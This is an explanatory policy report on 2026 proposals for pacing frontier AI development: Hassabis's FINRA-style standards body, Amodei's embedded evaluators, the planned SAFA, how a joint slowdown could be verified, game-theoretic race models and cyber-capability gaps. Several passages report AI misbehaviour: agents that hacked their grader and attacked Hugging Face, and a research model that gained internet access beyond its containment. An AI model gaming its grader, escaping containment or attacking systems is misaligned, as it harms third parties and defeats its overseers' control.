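On July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. Developers would share new models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

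The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable role and leaves each member to respond to warnings alone. If a body could ask every developer to wait at the same time, a careful company would lose fewer customers to a careless one.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work "before year-end" and that the heads of the other leading developers agreed with him at a high level. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea. Their praise did not commit them to any specific rules, since nobody had written any yet.

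Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan as a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Amodei had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He and Hassabis agreed that the US should set the terms and that the rules should cover only the most powerful models, but they disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say.

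For a few weeks, it seemed the body Hassabis proposed might get official backing. Three days after his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials drafted an executive order, 李 reports. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

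### What Amodei asked for

On September 12, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

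*Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted about 1,200 agents in that incident. Some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His estimate assumes that capabilities improve quickly but safeguards do not.

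His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What companies would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside testers ongoing access like that of employees | Require this of every frontier developer |
| Coordination among democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress | Help with the legal obstacles, including an antitrust waiver |
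| Global coordination | Follow whatever limits governments agree on | Seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states, and find ways to check compliance |

The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The global step could range from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a limit on how fast AI can build AI. Amodei considers the strongest version of this step unlikely.

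He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. In his words, "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act on their own and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of models that can. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes even one or two extra years of that work would greatly reduce the risk.

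Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and a contract that lets them publish their findings. Anthropic may remove details sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but not findings that are merely unflattering. Vonk points out that Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and writes the contract.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the evaluators had started work. It also outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

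### Altman, Musk and the talks between three companies

Elon Musk replied to the September essay with "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports both reactions. Neither man set a date or named a model his company would hold back under a common plan.

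OpenAI was more specific about standards. In mid-September it said it had been talking to Anthropic and Google for weeks, so the talks began before Amodei published his essay. Chris Lehane had already confirmed the talks when 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) described the standards body the three companies had in mind.

Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. There is no public sign that the body had opened by early December.

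### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 金融界 and 李, it would have four main tasks:

- supporting safety tests by third parties before a developer releases a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning promises that developers have already made voluntarily into specific standards
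- setting qualifications for the people and firms that audit models and laboratories

The third task may matter most. A developer that promises to test for dangerous abilities before release can keep that promise by testing for a week or for an afternoon. A standard could specify which tests to run, whether to switch off the filters first, how many attempts to allow and who checks the results. Companies' promises would then mean the same thing, and customers and rivals could tell when a company had broken its promise.

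Incident rules would also fill a gap. OpenAI stopped the July attack on its models' encrypted reasoning within days but told the public two months later. With a common deadline, the company with the most to lose from an early announcement would no longer decide when to disclose an attack.

The working group has considered several people to lead SAFA. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other candidates include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached some of the candidates and that some may no longer be under consideration.

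The two possible scientific advisers have ties that raise a question about their independence. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which would be among the first applicants if SAFA decides who qualifies as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. They probably know as much about testing frontier models as anyone, and the field is so small that almost every expert has similar ties. SAFA could handle this with ordinary recusal rules.

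### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). That description makes it sound like something three AI companies could set up by themselves.

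But FINRA's authority comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A brokerage that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

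| | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody, unless Congress acts |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | Presumably SAFA's own members or board |
| Penalty for breaking them | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | None made public |

Like FINRA, SAFA would have industry funding and expertise, but membership would be voluntary and it would have no supervisor. A developer that disliked a finding could resign and keep selling its models.

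Contracts might still give SAFA some force. Members could agree to pay a penalty for breaking a standard, and banks or insurers could buy only from developers that SAFA-approved auditors had checked. That could work reasonably well for testing and reporting, where compliance takes a company weeks and causes it some embarrassment. It would probably fail if a standard required a company to hold back its best model for months, because the company might then gain more by leaving than it would lose by paying any penalty it had agreed to.

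Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In a newsletter introducing that article, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators everywhere, so on paper he and Karpf both want compulsion. Karpf's objection applies more directly to SAFA, which the three companies plan to run without government backing.

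### What remains unsettled

SAFA has no agreed membership rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably join, but they have not said whether Microsoft, SpaceXAI or a smaller developer could vote or would only have to follow the standards.

The definition of a frontier model, which determines who has to pay for tests, is also undecided. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for which models need an assessment. According to 李, Meta and the open-weight developers expected to be exempt from the first round could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. The three founders would thus be setting a threshold that competitors would reach by catching up with them.

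The working group also hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to supplement the government's evaluations. CAISI can test in classified settings, whereas an industry body could probably hire faster and pay more. It would therefore make sense for CAISI to run weapons-related tests and SAFA to run the rest. Without that division, a developer might have to submit the same model twice.

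*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a separate, voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, somebody would have to decide which auditors were good enough. SAFA plans to do this, so the accord could give it the enforcement power it lacks, or the government could choose auditors itself and leave SAFA with little to do.

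### The opposition

The Trump administration has accused supporters of a joint slowdown of "moat-digging", and Trump feared in May that rules would weaken the American lead over China. The concern about China applies to a slowdown that bound only American companies, which could help Chinese developers. Strict entry rules are more open to the "moat-digging" charge because they would mainly hurt smaller American developers. The September accord avoids both problems because it is voluntary and covers audits and controls, not the pace of development.

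David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) responded that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. On Sacks's podcast in August, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". The claim is second-hand at best, but it shows why some investors suspect that Anthropic wants rules in order to dominate.

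Zuckerberg and Huang have both questioned the need for new AI regulation, and their public resistance to a regulator fits their companies' commercial interests. Meta trains its own models and had no part in planning SAFA, so it would risk having to follow standards that three rivals wrote. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. If Huang is right to dismiss the predictions of catastrophe, a slowdown would also needlessly delay useful products. Neither man rejects all oversight, given that both companies joined the September accord. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing, and he stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology.

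Developers of open-weight models fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry. Testing costs are part of the concern, but the larger problem is that some safety standards depend on a developer being able to monitor how customers use a model and cut off their access, which is impossible once the weights are public. A rule requiring such monitoring and cutoffs would effectively ban open weights, even without mentioning them.

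Anthropic answers that it tries to burden the leaders and spare their challengers. In a statement archived by The Code, the company points to SB 53, a California law it supported, which it says exempts developers below a $500 million threshold. It also wants CAISI to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. These arguments should reassure a start-up with a modest model, but they offer much less to Meta or to an open-weight developer whose next model reaches the frontier.

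Amodei has also given up a benefit that a company seeking protection would want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

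Amodei argues that a coordinated strategy would gain time without sacrificing the American lead over China, particularly if the US keeps its controls on chip exports. That depends on how large the lead is. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a newsletter that reported growing support for Hassabis's plan, also described how the Chinese company Moonshot AI had shocked the world with Kimi K3.

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but does not trust the competitors to restrain it. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies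 and policymakers sometimes set up a new body simply to respond to public concern.

### Who has actually slowed down

OpenAI has paused more than any other developer, and has done so alone. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In September it delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards, but still released it that month.

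The largest pause, at OpenAI, ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It began eight days after Amodei's essay, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI's own account, attributes it to a research model having gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped to repair its containment and then resumed. No competitor is known to have paused with it.

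OpenAI gave something up by pausing, and the pauses show that a frontier developer can interrupt its most important work and survive. They are weak evidence that it would do so for months, or because of a danger at another company. An eleven-day pause to fix a leak is more like one company's temporary shutdown after an accident than an agreement across the industry to slow down.

Anthropic has let in evaluators, a step none of its competitors had publicly matched when Amodei made the promise. Their access makes Anthropic's work easier to inspect but does not slow it down.

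No two frontier developers have announced a joint pause, and no public evidence suggests that they have privately agreed to one. An article in Lawfare describes such a pause as perhaps the most valuable safety measure the industry could take. Even if Congress removed the legal obstacles, the companies would still need a way to check on one another.

### How to verify a joint slowdown

A promise to limit "unchecked" progress is too vague to verify, so the companies would first need to choose something measurable to limit. Releases are the easiest to count because they are public, but limiting them alone would not address the danger from models used internally. A developer that delays a release can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were led by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

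If two developers instead agreed not to start any training run above a certain size for 90 days, an inspector would need a complete list of each company's chips, including rented ones. Anthropic rents chips in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. These hosts could confirm how many chips Anthropic was using, but they compete with it, and Google might well be a party to the same agreement.

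The inspector would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Electricity meters are not enough, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, which from outside can look a lot like serving customers. The inspector would need the records of individual computing jobs, and enough access to staff and code to tell whether those records had been falsified.

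Small inspection errors matter when a company has many chips. If the inspector misclassified 5% of a million chips, the company could secretly train on 50,000 of them for the full 90 days. That would provide as much computing as 100,000 chips running for 45 days.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem and calls them the key step for making any promise verifiable. An evaluator with a badge and a company laptop can notice a team that has gone quiet or a project missing from the records, but only if the company grants enough access. When METR spent six days at OpenAI in August investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not let it query the model that led the attack.

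Evaluators would also need to tell the other company what they had found. Anthropic's right to remove commercially sensitive details could interfere with this, because the size and timing of a secret training run are highly sensitive. The evaluator could instead publish only whether the company kept within the limit, much as an accountant signs off a company's books without publishing every invoice. Both companies would have to use the same definitions and trust the same evaluators, and SAFA could help by accrediting the evaluators.

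An evaluator who reports every three months could also reveal a broken 90-day promise only after it had expired. Weekly reports would let the other company respond while the agreement was still in force, but the companies would have to decide in advance what responses a violation allowed. The simplest response would be to resume training. That would deter a company that valued the slowdown, but not one that had already gained what it wanted by cheating.

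Even a reliable system among American companies would not cover Chinese developers, whose data centres American evaluators can't enter without the Chinese government's consent. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets each government warn the other after something goes wrong, but doesn't show either what the other's companies are training.

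## Whether sharing slows or speeds the race

No two frontier developers have agreed to slow down together, so sharing can affect the race only indirectly. It can change how far ahead the leader is, how much its rivals know, and how much each of them loses by coming second. Two papers on AI races, from 2013 and 2019, help separate these effects, although neither deals with limited releases.

### A race in which safety costs speed

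In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and careful teams are slower. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill and resources matter more than cutting corners.
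- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *Δ* is the lead, the difference in capability between the top two teams.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner then builds a successful AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

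If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins in equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The winner's safety level is:

*s* = *Δ* / *e* (or 1, if the lead is larger than the enmity)

The formula comes from the choice facing the second-place team. To overtake the leader, it would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so its expected payoff would be roughly *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader were any more careful than that, the second team would have a reason to cut its precautions and overtake.

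Suppose complete precautions take ten months and the leader is four months ahead, so its lead counts as 0.4. If enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table shows how different kinds of sharing would change that level. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 months | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
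| Sharing halves the lead | 2 of 10 months | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Sharing halves the lead, and a stake in the leader halves the enmity | 2 of 10 months | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Sharing cuts complete precautions to eight months | 4 of 8 months | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |

A limited release that taught a competitor how to train a better model would reduce the lead, possibly by half. Shared jailbreak collections and test tools are closer to the case in the last row, because they speed up precautions and do little to help anyone train a stronger model.

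Google's small stake in Anthropic would reduce the enmity by much less than half. If Google simply received 13.7% of the value of Anthropic's success, its enmity would fall from 0.8 to about 0.66. With a two-month lead, Anthropic's safety level would rise only from 0.25 to 0.30. The stake also helps only while Google is behind, because the formula depends on what the second team would lose. If Gemini overtook Claude, Google's shares in Anthropic would not reduce Anthropic's loss from coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise to share very large profits, which could also reduce how much the losing team loses.

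Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. But sharing technology usually also shrinks the lead. Their formula implies that sharing it makes the winner safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. The table shows results from their formulas for the highest enmity between teams (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, meaning capabilities range up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

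| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams don't know how close they are, neither cuts its precautions, because a small cut is unlikely to change who wins but makes winning more dangerous. Once both know they are almost level, a small cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to make one. Knowing that the lead is large doesn't offset this added danger, because a leader that was already taking every precaution can't take any more.

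Openness can be safer than partial secrecy when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a great deal. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.4, for example, the risk is 73% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 82% if each knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 60%, if neither team knows even its own capabilities.

Frontier developers can already examine the models their rivals sell, so tests like those of 2025 reveal little about who is ahead. The danger comes from sharing information about unreleased models, as in Musk's proposed reviews before release and some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. Under this model of the race, the careful approach is to share the fault and its fix but not the date or the full test scores. However, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

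### When rivals would hold back if they trusted each other

In the 2013 model, a team can't promise to be careful in return for a rival's promise to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, considered such agreements in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They say a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social impact, and otherwise defects. A cooperating company can still compete hard on everything else.

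Whether promises work depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone, a company prefers to hold back if the other does too. The payoffs below are invented, and only one of them differs between the two games.

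| The company | Its rival | Company's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Company's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always scores one point more than holding back, so trust makes no difference. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that chance is *p*, holding back scores 3*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%.

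Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to frontier developers in 2026.

| Condition | Meaning | What could help to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to hold back | Evaluators who report to both |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both hold back | Customers who pay more for well-tested models |
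| Low exposure | A company loses little by holding back alone | A short delay, or a stake in the rival |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by racing while the other waits | Fines, or liability for damage |
| Shared downside | Both suffer if both race | An accident that would bring strict rules for everyone |

If a fine cut the reward for racing alone from 2 to 1 in the stag hunt, a company would need only 33% confidence that its rival would cooperate. A large enough fine would also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues write that self-regulation has generally worked better among American nuclear operators than in the chemical industry, perhaps because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. SAFA, as planned, looks more like the chemical industry's scheme.

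Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because each can punish a breach next time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) draws on research into repeated games in which players can respond at any moment. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game played only once. AI that speeds up AI research makes an agreement more useful but also harder to keep, because a threat to retaliate in six months won't deter a company that believes its next model could put it permanently ahead.

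The 2019 paper also notes, more reassuringly, that companies often gain by arriving second, since they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. If being first is worth little, there is less pressure to cut safety. The paper does not predict whether this will be the case, and describes itself as an analysis of more pessimistic cases. Anthropic believes it will lose unless AI improves its own successors, which suggests that Anthropic, at least, expects being first to be valuable.

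Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved somewhat like players in a stag hunt over hacking tools. In 2026, each restricted access to its strongest security models while the other was doing the same, with no known agreement between them. Neither gave up much, however, because both kept selling their general models.

### Newer models of the race

Recent formal work disagrees about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain developers. In ordinary investment theory, a company that could make a very costly mistake does better to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the fear of coming second can cancel out this incentive to wait, so that rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe. This may be because a company that expects a competitor to launch an equally dangerous model anyway can't reduce the danger by holding back, so it considers only the prize for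 being first.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models when a company should launch. In one version, a launch is worth *π* / (*r* + *λ*), where *π* is yearly profit, *r* the interest rate and *λ* the yearly risk of ruin. Waiting can lower *λ*, but competitors who launch first take some of the profit. If *r* and *λ* are both 5%, a launch is worth ten times the yearly profit. If waiting cuts *λ* to 3%, that rises to 12.5 times. Ignoring income lost during the delay, the company should therefore wait unless competitors would take more than a fifth of its later profits.

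These two results depend on whose behaviour causes the danger. A company benefits from waiting if it can remove most of the risk by making its own model safer, but it benefits much less if the risk comes from a competitor who won't wait.

Governments can change that competitor's behaviour, at least at home. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In stag hunt terms, that could happen if each country feared a race more than it wanted to win one and believed that the others felt the same.

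### The shortest delay

A limited release protects the public only until attackers can use a comparable model from elsewhere. The following example uses invented dates to illustrate Just Security's case, in which copiers need only one of several similar models.

Suppose three companies finish models with equal hacking ability within two months of each other.

| Company | Model ready | Delay | Public release |
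|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 6 months | Month 6 |
| B | Month 1 | 3 months | Month 4 |
| C | Month 2 | None | Month 2 |

Attackers can use C's model from month 2. If a copier needs three months to train an open-weight imitation, anyone can download it in month 5, while A is still holding its model back. A loses four months of sales after C's release and protects hardly anybody, and extending its delay to a year would not help.

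If C waited until month 4, the public would gain two months. If all three waited until month 6, the imitation would not appear until month 9. But if a Chinese developer reached the same ability on its own in month 7 and published the weights, the companies' joint delay would give defenders seven months before an open-weight model appeared, and no agreement among American companies could extend that.

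Knowing this, A has little reason to wait six months unless it expects B and C to wait too. The shortest delay therefore depends on whether the developers trust each other, and competition law makes it hard for them to solve that problem with a contract.

The argument is weaker when companies can release a model without its most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. C's release in month 2 would then give attackers only the abilities its filters failed to block. Protection would depend on the weakest filters among the three companies, not on the earliest release date.

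### How soon others matched Mythos

OpenAI took about three weeks to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on isolated hacking tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on April 30. The difference between the two models on these tasks was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%.

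Anthropic's model was still better at long cyberattacks. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step break-in across a corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

OpenAI almost certainly built GPT-5.5 through its own work, since three weeks is far too short to have built it in response to Mythos and OpenAI was not on Glasswing's list of partners. Meserole gives some support for this in his written testimony, where he argues that Mythos was roughly on a trend that had been visible for years. Researchers had forecast a score of 87% on one programming test for early 2026, but leading models scored about 80% and Mythos 93%. AISI, by contrast, counted the April models among the largest jumps in hacking ability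 it had seen. Both may be right, since a programming score can rise steadily while a model suddenly becomes able to complete a whole attack.

The evidence for Google is only indirect. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Google had been a Glasswing partner since April and could have learned something from it. But it was still behind OpenAI, which had no known access to Mythos, so there is little sign that the limited release changed the order of the leading companies.

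The Chinese case is more complicated. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in one evaluator's tests of web page coding, and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text at a price 40% lower. Hacking tests gave a very different result. British and American government testers published theirs in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores:

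| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits for a browser component | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, it would have collected many examples of programming but very few of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The testers switched those filters off for the American models. The distillation explanation fits the scores, but Moonshot might also have concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

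Whatever the cause, the weakness did not last long. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four to five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic had predicted in June that many developers would have comparable models in six to twelve months, and Moonshot took slightly less time than that.

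### How large the lead is

Meserole told Congress in June that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months, according to Just Security. His written testimony does not include these figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It put this gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

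AISI calculated its range by comparing the release dates of models that performed similarly. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders.

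Others have made similar measurements. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's hacking index. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese and American models on general ability since 2023. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match earlier closed models' scores.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
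|---|---|---|
| Meserole, in Just Security | Foreign and US models | Once 12–18 months, 4–6 by June 2026 |
| AISI | Open and closed weights, hacking | 6–10 months in 2025, 4–7 in July 2026 |
| Barry | Open and closed weights, hacking | 6–7 months in October 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Raschka | Open and closed weights, general ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 |

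Most of the recent estimates put the gap between three and seven months. Meserole's earlier figure of 12–18 months is harder to accept, because on Epoch AI's index the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and never exceeded 14. The fall he describes, to 4–6 months, therefore probably overstates the change. He may have been referring to particular abilities or to a time before 2023. He also speaks for companies that want help against distillation, which gives them a reason to emphasize how much it has harmed them.

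AISI's figures show a smaller fall in the gap, and even that may not be a lasting trend. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held since July. But open-weight models, which anyone can download, have become much more capable, and a constant five-month gap gives defenders less protection when models improve faster. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, on tasks that both solved every time.

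### Whether the delay helped defenders

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Glasswing's first partners had about seven months between the April launch and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The organisations that Anthropic added in June had about five months. A small security company that first applied in October had between four and eight weeks.

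These are upper limits, because attackers could try other models sooner. By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed "The Last Ones" in tests with their safeguards off. Only those safeguards kept the public from using that ability, as one would expect from the shortest-delay argument.

Mozilla and other large companies used the time well, but many volunteer projects could not keep up with the reports they received. A longer delay would have helped those projects more than faster searching.

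Repairs can help attackers, because browser developers often publish a fix in their source code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. The more flaws a programme like Glasswing repairs in public, the more clues it gives attackers, so the time it gains is most useful to software makers that can deliver updates quickly.

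*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an episode some called "Black October", when many serious flaws came to light at once. Emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs, and expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. If he is right, a few months' delay covers only the start of the repair work, but it still helps because defenders who start early can repair the most widely used software first.

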